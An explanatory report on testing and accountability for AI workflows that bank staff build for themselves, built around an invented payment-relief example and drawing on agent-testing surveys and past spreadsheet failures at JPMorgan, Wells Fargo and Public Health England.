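# In-house AI workflows that make consequential decisions: testing and accountability

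## What are in-house AI workflows, and when is nobody answerable for them?

An in-house AI workflow is a sequence of steps that an organisation's staff set up for their own work, with at least one step performed by a language model (a program that produces text in response to text). The builders need not be programmers. They write instructions in ordinary English, connect the model to the company's files or databases, and have the result sent to a place such as an inbox or a case system. Many of these workflows do minor tasks such as summarising meetings or sorting mail, but some decide who gets money.

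The following example is invented, but its workflow has the parts that a real one would have. A bank's operations team handles letters from borrowers who have fallen behind, or expect to, and who ask for payment relief, such as a pause in repayments or smaller instalments for a few months. About 20,000 requests arrive in a year, or roughly 80 each working day. The team spends two weeks building a workflow to deal with them. A language model reads the letter, looks up the borrower's account and drafts a reply that grants or refuses relief. A clerk sees the draft and clicks to approve it.

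| Part | What it is | In the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The material that starts a run | The borrower's letter |
| Prompt | Standing written instructions to the model | A page on how to weigh hardship and word a reply |
| Model | The program that produces the text | A vendor's language model |
| Retrieved documents | Texts that the software finds and adds for the case at hand | The bank's relief policy |
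| Tools | Functions that read from other systems or act on them | An account lookup; after approval, an entry in the loan system and a letter to the borrower |
| Approval step | A point where a person must consent before the run goes on | The clerk's click |
| Log | A record of each run | Whatever the team chose to save |

Any row of this table except the last can change a borrower's outcome. A grant could become a refusal because of one sentence in the prompt about being careful with repeat requests, an out-of-date policy document, or a lookup that returns the wrong account. For this reason, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft whose first author once ran the US regulator of national banks, treats the whole deployment as the thing to assess. It defines a deployment as a particular model version together with its surrounding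 software, tools, access rights, operating environment and accountable owner, at a stated time. A product that can only read data in a test environment carries a different risk from the same product with access to live systems. A vendor's test results can therefore show what the model is capable of, but not how the operations team's workflow treats borrowers.

Hsu and colleagues write mostly about agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions rather than only producing text. The payment-relief workflow is an agent in this sense because it writes to the loan system and sends letters, though it does either only after someone clicks.

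### Drafting, recommending and deciding

A workflow drafts when it supplies the wording and a person settles the substance. It recommends when it proposes an outcome and a person chooses whether to adopt it. It decides when the outcome follows from its output without anyone else's judgement. Hsu and colleagues report that at DBS, a Singaporean bank, agents draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. In the invented bank, the draft already contains the words "we are unable to grant", so the workflow is at least recommending an outcome, whatever the team calls it.

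How much damage an action can do is separate from how independently the software acts. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, mainly by how easy they are to undo. They rate drafts and recommendations as fully reversible, messages to customers as hard to reverse, and payments as irreversible. On this scale, a tool that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval is riskier than a fully autonomous agent that can only read.

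Classifying recommendations as reversible assumes that somebody might reverse them. If the clerk approves every draft, right or wrong, the approval step only adds a few seconds' delay, and the model, not the clerk, makes the decision.

A 100% approval rate alone does not prove this, because a careful clerk would also approve everything if every draft were correct. The clerk's response to a wrong draft is what matters. Hsu and colleagues therefore do not accept the software's settings as evidence that a human is in control. They want evidence in the approval logs that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject proposals. If the logs show reflexive acceptance, they class the deployment at a higher level of autonomy, even if the configuration requires approval of every action. They also suggest planting wrong proposals, and intercepting them before they take effect, to measure how many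 the reviewers notice.

The European Union's Court of Justice (CJEU) reached a related conclusion about credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, calculates the probability that a person will meet payment commitments, and lenders use the score. EU data protection law restricts certain automated decisions about people. SCHUFA produced its score automatically, but it was less clear that the score was a decision, since the lender grants or refuses the loan. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. The decisive fact, highlighted in the law firm TLT's note *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, was that the bank would refuse the loan in almost all cases if the score was poor.

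The judgment concerned two separate firms, one that produced the scores and one that made the loans. It does not settle what follows when a bank's own clerk uses the bank's own model, or how much thought the clerk must give a decision before it stops counting as automated. But the judges looked at what the lender did with the score rather than what anyone called it, and that approach can readily be applied to a clerk using a model's output.

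### Consequential decisions, and how staff-built tools escape checking

A consequential decision materially affects a person's money, work, rights, health or safety, or the organisation's own solvency or legal position. Refusing a borrower payment relief is consequential because the borrower may default as a result. Automated decisions without such effects, such as choosing which meeting room to book, don't need much attention.

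This is wider than the legal test in the SCHUFA case. According to an analysis in Verfassungsblog (2023), the EU provision applies only when there is a decision about an individual, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects or significantly affects that person. A workflow that miscalculates how much cash a bank needs to hold might threaten the bank without harming any identifiable individual. A loan refusal is also just as serious for the borrower whether or not a clerk glanced at it.

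Validation is a check, before and during use, that a system does what people use it for and that they know its limits. The idea comes from banks, which have long used statistical models to set prices and judge borrowers. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, validation covers whether a model performs as expected, how reliable it is and where its limits lie, and it normally happens before the model is first used. Three US agencies issued the guidance in April 2026, and it does not cover generative or agentic AI.

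Validating a workflow takes more than trying it out. A builder who runs some old letters through the payment-relief workflow and likes the replies has tested it informally. To validate it, someone would have to find out which kinds of letter it gets wrong and how often, and whether those findings still hold after the next change to the prompt or model.

Long before language models, business staff were building spreadsheets, macros and small programs for their own use, without the IT department. These are called end-user computing tools. In *Reducing business risk when your users create solutions*, an article for the British computing institute BCS, Mann writes that the builders generally have no formal IT training and do not follow coding standards. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) requires financial firms to test and approve systems before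 use, and extends this duty, in proportion to risk, to systems "developed or managed by users outside the ICT function" (information and communication technology).

The payment-relief workflow belongs to this family because of how the team built it, but it relies on a language model. A patient colleague can work out why a spreadsheet gave a particular figure by reading it cell by cell. Nobody can read a language model that way, and the rules the team wrote in the prompt only partly determine its answer.

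### Who is supposed to check: the business, risk staff and audit

Banks divide the control of risk among three groups, called the three lines of defence. The Basel Committee, the international body of banking supervisors, gives each group a job in its guidelines *Operational risk* (2026). Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events, and it includes legal risk.

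The business unit runs the activity, so it has to identify the risks in its own work, set up controls and report any risk that remains. Independent risk staff then assess those risks and controls themselves. They challenge the business unit's assessment and must be able to show evidence that they did. Audit reviews the work of both and checks whether the people who carry out validation are really independent. A large bank's risk staff should report separately from the units that take the risks, while a small bank may manage with separation of duties and independent review.

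Other organisations use the same scheme. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) revised its version in July 2026, and *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) describes it as meant for organisations of different sizes and regulatory environments. Internal audit is not mandatory everywhere, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, and a charity or a small agency that hands out grants may have a business unit and little else.

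In the invented bank, the operations team is the business unit. It built the workflow, tried it out, uses it every day and employs the clerk who approves the drafts. Risk staff can challenge any of this only once they know about it, and the duty to identify risks starts with the team. A team that thinks of its workflow as a quicker way to write letters has no particular reason to report it as a new way of making credit decisions.

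### What it means to be accountable

People often call an official or a company "accountable" as praise for behaving openly and fairly. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes this sense, accountability as a virtue, from accountability as a mechanism, which is an arrangement that lets someone call someone else to account. The second sense is the useful one here because we can check whether such an arrangement exists.

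In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum can be, for example, a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist.

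Some scholars hold that accountability requires only reporting, justifying and debating. Bovens argues that it also requires the possibility of consequences, because only that separates being held to account from volunteering information. The consequences need not follow, and they need not be punishments. He avoids the word "sanction" because many ombudsmen cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress for people. Fines, a ruined reputation and a forum's power to block or amend the decision all count as consequences. A borrower in difficulty will probably care most about the power to block or amend the decision.

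Transparency falls short of accountability for a similar reason. It gives forums information they can use, but it does not by itself require anyone to answer to a particular forum. If the invented bank printed "we use AI to help handle requests" at the bottom of every letter, it would be more transparent, but nobody would have to explain a refusal.

An accountability gap is a situation in which no identifiable person can explain a decision, correct it and bear consequences for it. This sets a higher standard for accountability than Bovens does, because it requires a person, where he accepts an organisation, and adds the power to correct. The borrower can still complain to an ombudsman or sue the bank, which may well have to pay compensation. But a bank can explain itself only through people. If none of them knows why the letter went out, the bank can pay without being able to justify the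 refusal or prevent the next one.

### Three ways to lose the answer

Suppose the payment-relief workflow refuses a borrower in March, and the borrower complains in September. Bovens's definition shows where the complaint can get stuck.

The bank's complaints officer can ask about the workflow only if they know it exists. The file contains the refusal letter and the name of the clerk who approved it. If the operations team never told the risk or IT staff about the workflow, the officer can't tell from the file that a model wrote the letter, and will treat the refusal as one clerk's judgement. In that case, nobody in a position to question the workflow's builders knows about it. Software that staff use for work without the knowledge or approval of those responsible for technology and risk is called shadow IT, or shadow AI if the tool is an AI. Institutions can lose track of approved tools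 too. Hsu and colleagues write that many struggle to say consistently which agents are in production and what those agents may do. The usual remedy is an inventory, a list of the workflows in use with their owners and purposes.

Suppose the officer does find the workflow. To explain the refusal, somebody must then recover the letter, the account as it stood in March, the policy text the software retrieved, the prompt, the model version, the draft, and any changes the clerk made. By September the account has changed, a colleague may have reworded the prompt, and the vendor may have replaced the model. If the log holds only the final letter, rerunning the case shows only what the workflow would produce in September. Asking the model why it refused produces new text that may sound sensible but isn't a record of how the decision was made in March.

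The later stages of accountability cannot proceed without the facts. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen, who counts establishing facts and assigning causality as part of accountability itself. The judges in the SCHUFA case saw a similar problem. TLT notes that if they had ruled the other way, the agency would have had no duty to explain the logic of its score, and the bank would not have had the information to explain it.

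Suppose instead that the log is complete, and the officer can see that the prompt misstated the bank's policy. Somebody must now answer for the error and correct it. The clerk can answer for a click but cannot edit the prompt. The colleague who wrote the prompt can edit it, but has no authority over relief policy and may have changed jobs. The head of operations remembers agreeing to a time-saving tool. IT staff run the platform and the vendor supplies the model, and each can truthfully describe part of what happened. Lawyers and philosophers have theories about how to divide responsibility in such cases, but the borrower has a more basic need for an owner, a named person who answers for the workflow's purpose, performance and consequences. That person must have the power to stop the workflow and to reopen the other refusals that the faulty prompt has produced since March.

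## How are they built, and how much testing do they get?

The hypothetical bank's team needed only two weeks to build the workflow because most of it already existed. The vendor supplied the model, and the relief policy and account system had been in place for years. The team added a page of instructions and some connections.

Professional developers work in much the same way. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) studied how organisations build and test agents that have real users. It draws on interviews with 20 development teams and 306 survey responses from practitioners, all collected between April and November 2025. The main analysis uses the 86 responses about systems in production or a pilot. Fourteen of the 20 teams used a vendor's model without training it further, and 16 fixed the order of the steps in advance instead of letting the agent plan its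 own work. In the survey, 79% wrote their prompts by hand, some with a language model's help. About two-thirds of the systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

The payment-relief workflow fits this description, and someone who has never run a software project could build it. Organisations often run their checks as part of software projects, so a workflow built outside one may miss them.

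### From trial to routine use without a review

In the invented bank, an employee might start by pasting a dozen old letters into the model. The employee likes the replies and the next week uses it on new letters, correcting each draft before sending it. Colleagues ask for a copy of the prompt. Pasting in account details is slow, so someone connects the model to the account lookup, using access the team already has. A month later the team lets the workflow record approved outcomes in the loan system and send the letters. The people who used to write replies move to other work, and one clerk now approves about 80 drafts a day.

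At some point in this sequence, the team began using a tool to decide who gets payment relief, though nobody outside the team had examined it and no particular day stands out as the launch. Reviews usually start with an event, such as a purchase, a new vendor, a software release or a request for unusual access. The team bought nothing, used an approved vendor, released no software through the IT department and relied on permissions its staff already had. Hsu and colleagues describe the general problem that a deployment can outgrow its limits "without any explicit institutional decision".

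The evidence from the trial also becomes less relevant as the team relies more on the drafts. The first employee could tell from a dozen good replies that the drafts were worth correcting. Sending them uncorrected requires a higher standard, and twelve letters are too few to show that the drafts meet it. But by the time the clerk is approving 80 a day, the team has used the tool for months and may feel that this counts as testing.

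Many of the developers whom Pan and colleagues interviewed start with internal users because errors there do less harm and experts can catch them. This is sensible for an agent that drafts bug reports for engineers. The payment-relief workflow is also internal, because its only user is a clerk, but its mistakes harm the borrower. Classifying risk by who uses the tool would wrongly label it low-risk.

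### Company platforms, approved tools and personal accounts

Staff can build such a workflow on a platform the company provides for the purpose, in a general tool it approved for something else, or in a personal account nobody approved. These options differ in how much the company can see.

The best-known company platform is Eliza, which belongs to BNY, a large US bank that holds and moves assets for other institutions. Hsu and colleagues write that BNY reports 20,000 employees building agents on it. They cite a December customer story by OpenAI (2025), one of the platform's model suppliers. In it, OpenAI reports 20,000 employees "actively building" agents and more than 125 live use cases. Both numbers also appear on the *Technology & Innovation* page of BNY's website, which refers readers to OpenAI for more. In another version of that page, BNY writes only of "thousands of employees" and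 "hundreds of use cases".

In BNY's *Annual Report 2025*, chief executive Robin Vince separately tells shareholders that nearly 50% of employees are building agents. BNY has nearly 50,000 employees, so that would be somewhat under 25,000 people. The bank itself therefore reports a number of this size, but neither BNY nor OpenAI explains what counts as building an agent, and a training exercise might qualify. The two companies are also not independent of each other, since Vince sits on OpenAI's board, according to Axios' *AI in the C-suite* (2026).

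BNY also has far more builders than tools in production. In the annual report, it counts 160 AI solutions in production and 134 "digital employees", its name for agents that work autonomously alongside staff. On its website, BNY includes predictive analytics and anomaly detection among its production tools, so not all of them are agents that employees built. If half of the 20,000 builders have finished one agent each, nearly all of those agents fall outside the production count.

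BNY reviews what goes into production. OpenAI describes a data use review board, a release board that reconsiders projects before launch, and a senior council for high-impact or novel cases. Employees must complete training before they can use Eliza, and the platform applies standard permissions and monitoring to everything they build on it. At first, employees could build agents only for themselves. Certain teams can now share an agent with up to ten colleagues, but OpenAI doesn't say whether a shared agent counts as production and goes before the release board.

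A limit of ten colleagues restricts how many people can use an agent, but it does little to limit how much the agent decides. Eleven people could easily handle all of the invented bank's 80 requests a day. Even a bank with a serious approval process could therefore have to decide whether that process covers small shared agents. This is not evidence that BNY has a workflow like the invented bank's.

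According to Hsu and colleagues, JPMorgan, Citi and Wells Fargo have comparable platforms. The payments company Stripe also runs one, which connects a single agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools.

On the second route, the bank has bought a general assistant for summarising meetings and drafting emails. Before the purchase, specialists checked where the vendor stores data and whether it trains its models on customers' text. Pan and colleagues found teams handling privacy this way, with contracts that stop model providers from training on user data. Such a contract protects the borrower's letter but does not ensure that the assistant applies the relief policy correctly. The specialists had no reason to check that, because nobody had proposed using the assistant for it. The operations team can then build its workflow while following every rule about the product.

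A personal account is outside the company's systems. On 5 May 2026 Community Bank, a Pennsylvania lender, learned that someone had handled customer information with an AI application the bank had not authorised. Its parent company, CB Financial Services, disclosed this to the US securities regulator in a *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The exposed data included names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth. The company judged the incident material because of the volume and sensitivity of the data, but expected no material effect on its finances.

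The filing confirms the unauthorised application and the exposure, but it does not mention an employee or an approved alternative. In the trade press, Tearsheet's *Why banks can’t policy their way out of shadow AI* reports that the bank already offered its staff an AI tool, but an employee preparing a presentation used a personal account on a personal device instead. The bank says it contacted the vendor in time to keep the data out of model training (Pape, 2026, *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach*).

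Corey Gross of Q2 Holdings, which sells software to banks, told Tearsheet that employees bypass an approved tool when it doesn't get the job done. This is plausible, but it is a supplier's general view, not an account of this employee's reasons. The case does show that offering an approved tool does not close the third route.

This was a data leak, and the AI application made no decision about a customer. Banks have legal reasons to watch for files leaving their systems, because sending customer data to an outside AI platform without authorisation may breach the US rule on safeguarding it, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). That monitoring would not catch a wrong refusal letter, which the bank sends through its normal channel.

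One case also can't show how common such accounts are. Some surveys of "shadow AI" come from companies that sell products to address the problem. CIO Dive, for example, cites a report by Collibra, a seller of data governance software, that fewer than half of companies have established AI governance policies. Surveys that ask employees whether they use unapproved tools also don't separate people who use them to polish an email from people who use them to refuse a loan. Research by people with nothing to sell is a better guide, and the best available evidence is about how builders test their agents.

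### How much testing builders do

Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 (75%) evaluated their agents without a benchmark set, a fixed collection of tasks with expected outputs. For the payment-relief workflow, the set would be past letters, each with the outcome that the policy requires. The other five built their own sets. One had experts label the answers from scratch, and four used existing material such as logs and support tickets.

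The 15 teams still did some testing. They compared versions on different users, asked for feedback and monitored the running system. Such methods work well when the builder finds out about mistakes, as when an engineer complains about a useless bug report. But a borrower who is wrongly refused a loan sees only the refusal, and may assume that the bank applied its policy. One of the interviewed teams had a similar problem with an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approvals. The team learned of errors only later, through financial losses or delays for patients.

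Benchmark sets are scarce partly because they take so much work to build. Regulated fields have little public data, and two teams reported spending months collecting and labelling their own. A team without a fixed set has trouble telling whether a change helped. Developers told Pan and colleagues that prompts and tests become tuned to one model's behaviour, so switching to a newer model can break a working agent. Some teams keep the old model running alongside the new one for this reason.

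Only 39% of survey respondents compared their agent with a non-agent baseline, meaning the existing software or the people who did the work before, and 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed. The invented bank has a baseline because its clerks answered these letters for years. The clerks also made mistakes, and unless the bank measures how often, it cannot know whether the workflow treats borrowers better or worse than before. It will probably know how many hours the workflow saves. In the survey, 80% of practitioners gave productivity as a reason for building an agent, and 12% gave reducing risk. The interviewed teams commonly measured success by the time a task took.

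The paper's summary also states that 74% of the systems depend primarily on human evaluation. Only 31 respondents answered the question, and they could choose several methods. 52% also used a language model to judge outputs, and 42% used fixed rules. The answers show that human checking is common, but not how much the systems depend on it. They also combine evaluating a system, as when an expert grades trial outputs before launch, with operating it, as when a user approves outputs during the working day. The user's approvals would count towards the 74% even if the user never rejected anything.

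Companies that sell AI products report similar habits. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27 of them for *AlphaEval*. Seven (25.9%) had no explicit criteria for evaluating their product, and 19 (70.4%) relied on developers to test it as a side task. Seventeen (63%) had low confidence that updating the model improved the product, as one would expect if many have no fixed standard for comparing versions.

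Lu and colleagues also built a benchmark from 94 tasks supplied by seven companies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64 out of 100 inside one commercial agent product and 53 inside another. Newer models have since overtaken it, but the 11-point gap came entirely from the software around the model, which staff largely assemble themselves in an in-house workflow.

Neither study sampled the tools that bank staff build for themselves. Pan and colleagues interviewed software and machine-learning engineers, mostly in the Americas, and recruited survey respondents through professional networks, an online course and events about agents. Of the systems whose field they knew, 44% were in finance and banking, but a system could belong to several fields, and the main results on testing combine all fields. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common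 a practice is. The firms in the *AlphaEval* survey sell AI products, so their customers can leave if the product is bad.

A bank's in-house workflows could get less testing than these systems, because the people who build them have other jobs, or more, because banks employ specialists to challenge models. Neither study's sample supports an estimate for banks. The studies do show that skilled teams whose job includes testing often put agents into use without a fixed set of right answers to test against, and an operations team is unlikely to create one unless asked.

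### Why risk staff miss these workflows

An inventory usually depends on a form in which someone in the business unit describes the tool and its purpose. Risk staff use the form to decide how closely to look. The operations team in the invented bank may honestly write "helps draft letters", or write nothing. The second route makes this worse, because the inventory already lists the office assistant, with the vendor's name and the approval date. That entry stays the same whether staff use the assistant to summarise meetings or to refuse relief.

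An accurate inventory entry can also go out of date without anyone at the bank reporting a change. *Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) explains why inventories that suit traditional models fail for agents. A credit scorecard keeps the same inputs and formula until someone deliberately replaces it. An agent's purpose can shift when an employee rewrites the prompt, its inputs can shift when another agent sends it different material, and its earlier test results can stop applying when the provider updates the model, which happens outside the bank's own procedures.

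The number of agents on a shared platform adds to the difficulty. Hsu and colleagues point out that employees can create and alter agents there much faster than elsewhere, and that what an agent can do depends largely on controls in the platform itself. Filling in a separate form for each of several thousand agents would miss a fault in those controls, such as the platform giving every agent too much access to customer data.

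### Finding them anyway

Risk staff can look for workflows without waiting for anyone to declare them. Each method below would find some versions of the payment-relief workflow and miss others.

| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Platform registry | Agents on the company platform, with their builders, prompts and tools | Workflows built anywhere else |
| Scan of configuration files | Agents whose settings are in a shared code store | Prompts that staff keep in a document or a chat window |
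| Access logs | Accounts that call a model or read unusually many customer records | Personal devices, and agents that use an employee's own login |
| Billing records | Teams that spend money on models | Free accounts and flat-rate licences |
| Amnesty: a period for declaring tools without punishment | Tools that only their users know about, including personal accounts | Tools that staff forget, think trivial or are still afraid to mention |

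A registry is the most complete of these for agents on its own platform, because the platform can record each agent when someone creates it. A BNY spokesperson told CIO Dive that Eliza gives the bank a single "pane of glass" for overseeing its agents. Hsu and colleagues propose that platforms also store the tools, data and permissions that an agent actually received in each session. They note that this shows only what an agent could do, not how well it did it. A registry may list a "letter helper" with access to the loan system without showing that it refuses relief.

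Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj propose automating the search. Their software would scan configuration files on a schedule and after every change, record each agent's model, tools and prompt fingerprint, and block any agent without a valid test result from running. It would catch a colleague's rewording of the prompt the same day. So far they have tried the scheme only in a simulation with 17 agents, and it works only if builders keep their agents' settings in files the software can read, which employees who work in a chat window do not do.

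Logs are also hard to interpret, because if the workflow reads borrowers' accounts with the clerk's login, its activity is recorded as the clerk's. Giving each agent its own identity removes the ambiguity, and OpenAI reports that BNY does this for its digital employees. Spending is a poor guide to importance as well. Handling eighty letters a day might cost less than running one programmer's coding agent, so a list of teams sorted by AI spending could put the payment-relief workflow near the bottom.

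Most of these methods fail when an employee uses a personal account on a personal device, as in the Community Bank case. Monitoring outgoing files may catch an upload, but it will not catch an employee who retypes the facts of a case on a phone. An amnesty may be the only way to learn of such use, and a second amnesty will work only if the bank did not shut down everything that staff declared in the first.

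Risk staff can also start from the decisions instead of the tools. They could pick 20 recent refusals of payment relief and ask the people who sent them to show how each letter came about. This would probably uncover the workflow whichever route the team had taken, and it needs no special software. But it covers only the decisions that someone thinks to list. For example, a workflow that sorts hardship letters by urgency might leave some borrowers waiting until they default, without producing any refusal letters to check.

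## What did earlier unofficial office tools get wrong?

Three failures of older office tools are publicly documented in enough detail to follow. They happened at JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, two large US banks, and at Public Health England (PHE), the agency that collected England's COVID-19 test results. In each case, a routine calculation or file transfer went wrong without anyone noticing, and people relied on the result. These tools were not shadow IT in the strict sense, because all three organisations knew they were using them, and only JPMorgan's was clearly a spreadsheet built by one specialist.

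### JPMorgan's risk spreadsheet

In 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office lost heavily on credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. One of its traders became known as the "London Whale" because his positions were so large. According to *How to Keep Your Spreadsheets Out of the Headlines* (Campbell, 2016), the bank controlled the desk's risk by limiting its value-at-risk (VaR), which it calculated in a spreadsheet. VaR is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example on one trading day in twenty. A lower VaR estimate allowed the desk to hold larger positions without exceeding its limit.

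In *The Importance of Excel*, the law professor James Kwak (2013) uses the appendix to the bank's own task force report to describe the model. The office wanted a new VaR model for this portfolio and gave the job to a London-based mathematician who had worked for a company that built analytical models. The resulting model was a series of Excel spreadsheets, and someone had to copy and paste data from one to the next to run it.

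An internal team, the Model Review Group, examined the model and noticed the copying and pasting. It also noticed that the model gave rarely traded holdings the same price from one day to the next, which made them look less volatile than they were. The group approved the model anyway, but said that it should be automated and the pricing flaw fixed. After the losses, the group discovered that nobody had automated the model and that it contained several more errors.

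The best known of these errors was in a single formula. The modeller meant to measure the change in a rate by subtracting the old rate from the new one and dividing by their average, but the spreadsheet divided by their sum. Since the sum of two numbers is twice their average, every movement came out at half its proper size. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or about 4.8%, instead of 10/105, or about 9.5%. The error also halved the calculated volatility, which is the typical size of these movements. The output would not have looked odd, because the figures still rose and fell on the right days.

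JPMorgan first reported the office's VaR for the first quarter of 2012 as $67 million and later restated it as $129 million, almost double. The restatement shows how much the choice of model mattered, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the formula error. The unchanging prices also lowered VaR, and the task force wrote only that the error "likely" halved volatility.

Kwak points out that an error in the other direction would not have lasted. If the spreadsheet had doubled volatility, the traders would have hit their limits and the office's own analysts would have examined the model to find out why. Because the actual error allowed larger positions, they had no such reason to check. Kwak concludes that banks probably understate VaR in general. One case is limited evidence for that, but the mechanism is plausible and applies to the invented bank. If the payment-relief workflow granted every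 request, the cost would soon show up in the accounts. If it refused slightly too many, the team would have little reason to investigate.

Senior people did face consequences. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) reports that the bank replaced the office's senior management, took back as much pay as it could from those most immediately involved, and cut chief executive Jamie Dimon's pay from $23 million to $11.5 million. Two US regulators imposed consent orders, which are binding agreements to fix problems. The task force also found that Dimon "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told", according to the trade publication CFO. In Bovens's terms, the board was a forum that could ask questions and impose consequences, and it did both. The spreadsheet placed no trades, and a correct VaR might not have prevented the losses. The bank could also absorb them, since it still earned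 a record $21.3 billion that year.

### Wells Fargo's refused borrowers

Wells Fargo's customers were much less able to absorb a mistake. In August 2018 the bank disclosed a calculation error in a tool that helped decide who could have a mortgage modification, which changes the terms of a loan so that a struggling borrower can keep paying. The tool did much the same job as the payment-relief workflow. It is unclear who built it or how the bank had tested it.

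A lender that begins foreclosure, the process of repossessing a home, incurs lawyers' fees. Wells Fargo's tool included these fees when it calculated whether a borrower qualified for a mortgage modification under a federal programme or under the rules of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy mortgages. It overstated the fees, so some borrowers who qualified appeared not to, and some never received an offer they could have accepted. According to HousingWire's *Wells Fargo reveals software error wrongly denied much-needed mortgage modifications*, the bank never charged borrowers these fees. Borrowers therefore had no inflated bill that might have prompted a complaint.

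The bank published two counts of the damage. The first comes from HousingWire and the Associated Press (2018), and the second from Fortune (2018).

| | August 2018 | November 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Period reviewed | 13 April 2010 to 20 October 2015 | 15 March 2010 to 30 April 2018 |
| Customers wrongly refused | About 625 | 870 |
| Of these, homes lost to foreclosure | About 400 | About 545 |

An internal review found the error. In August, the bank said it had fixed the tool in late 2015. Three months later, it had expanded its review to cover cases up to April 2018, when it introduced new controls. Anyone who had relied on the 2015 fix would have stopped counting affected cases too early.

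The 870 wrong refusals over the eight years averaged about two a week across a national mortgage lender, so a manager watching the weekly total of refusals would almost certainly have missed them. Comparing the tool's fee with the lawyers' actual charges for a modest sample of borrowers might have exposed the problem in the first year.

Wells Fargo set aside $8 million for the affected customers, or $12,800 for each of the 625 in the first count, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo sets aside $8M to cover loan-mod mistakes*. Class Law Group's *Wells Fargo Loan Modification Lawsuit*, a web page by lawyers who represent borrowers, describes cheques of around $10,000 and an offer of mediation for anyone who wanted more. The bank also maintained that there was no clear "cause and effect" between the error and the foreclosures, IEEE Spectrum's *Wells Fargo Quietly Reveals “Calculation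 Error” That Affected Customers’ Mortgage Loans* (2018) reports. The bank has a point, since some of these borrowers would have lost their homes even with a modification, but nobody can now tell which ones because the error kept them all from getting one.

### The missing COVID-19 cases

Public Health England (PHE) used an automated process to transfer positive COVID-19 test results from laboratories to its central data systems. The results then went into the daily published figures and to contact tracers, who warned people that they might have caught the virus. Overnight on Friday 2 October 2020, staff discovered that some results had not arrived. *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) put the number at 15,841 over eight days.

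Baroness Harding, who ran the contact-tracing service, gave the official explanation on 12 October in a letter to a committee of the UK Parliament. She wrote that as testing increased, some Excel files "exceeded their file size threshold" and the process did not upload them. She denied that an old file format was to blame, but did not say whether the threshold was a number of rows. People often describe the failure as Excel running out of rows. Engadget reported at the time that Excel's limit of 1,048,576 rows per sheet was the suspected cause, but that PHE had not confirmed it.

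In this case, the process contained no wrong formula and worked until the epidemic grew, so a test with the previous month's files would have passed. A simple check that compared the number of results leaving the laboratories with the number arriving, and raised an alarm if they differed, would have caught the failure on the first day.

Everyone who tested positive still received their result on time. The delay affected their contacts, who went on meeting people without knowing that they might be infected. Harding wrote that 11,968 of the cases, about 75%, should have been reported between 30 September and 2 October, so the delay was short for most of them, but nearly 3,900 cases were older. By the morning of 12 October, tracers had reached 79% of the people who had tested positive. Harding argued that the short delays limited the harm, but she was responsible for the service that had to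 clear the backlog, and her letter gives no estimate of how many infections resulted.

The health secretary told the House of Commons that the error "should never have happened", as Digital Health's *Investigation launched after IT error misses thousands of Covid-19 cases* (2020) reports. The committee's chair asked what certification the Excel-based system had gone through, given that safety depended on it. In reply, Harding mentioned automated and manual checks, a review of all systems and a replacement already under construction, but did not name any certification. The immediate fix was to split large files into smaller ones.

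### How often spreadsheets are wrong

Three famous failures cannot show how common such errors are. Raymond Panko, a professor at the University of Hawaii, has collected research on that question for decades. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) covers 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets on their own. On average, 3.9% of the cells they produced were wrong. The paper also covers separate studies in which inspectors spent several days on each of 85 spreadsheets that organisations were using, and found errors in 94% of them.

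Even when few cells are wrong, most spreadsheets can be wrong, because calculations build on each other. If a result depends on *n* cells, and each independently has a probability *p* of being wrong, the probability that at least one of them is wrong is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Error rate per cell | Result depends on 25 cells | Result depends on 100 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39% | 9% | 32% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% |
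| 3.9% | 63% | 98% |

Even a builder ten times as careful as the average participant would therefore get about a third of the 100-cell results wrong.

Across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people who inspected a spreadsheet found 60% of the errors on average. People tend to miss the same errors, so two such inspectors would together miss more than the 16% expected if their misses were independent. In an experiment Panko cites, experienced developers looked for 14 planted errors. Fewer than one in ten found the three hardest, and nobody found all 14. Omissions are especially hard to see because there is no wrong cell to look at.

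The 85 spreadsheets behind the 94% figure are probably not typical, because most were inspected in commercial audits, and a firm is more likely to pay for several days of checking when a spreadsheet is large or important. The error rate also depends on the audit method. Panko's earlier review, *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), counted errors in only 24% of 367 audited spreadsheets, but in at least 86% of those in the more recent and more thorough audits. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008) adds that field studies have no common definition of an error and no common way of looking for one. The 94% also includes every spreadsheet with at least one error, whether that error changes a loan decision or only the third decimal place of an unused total.

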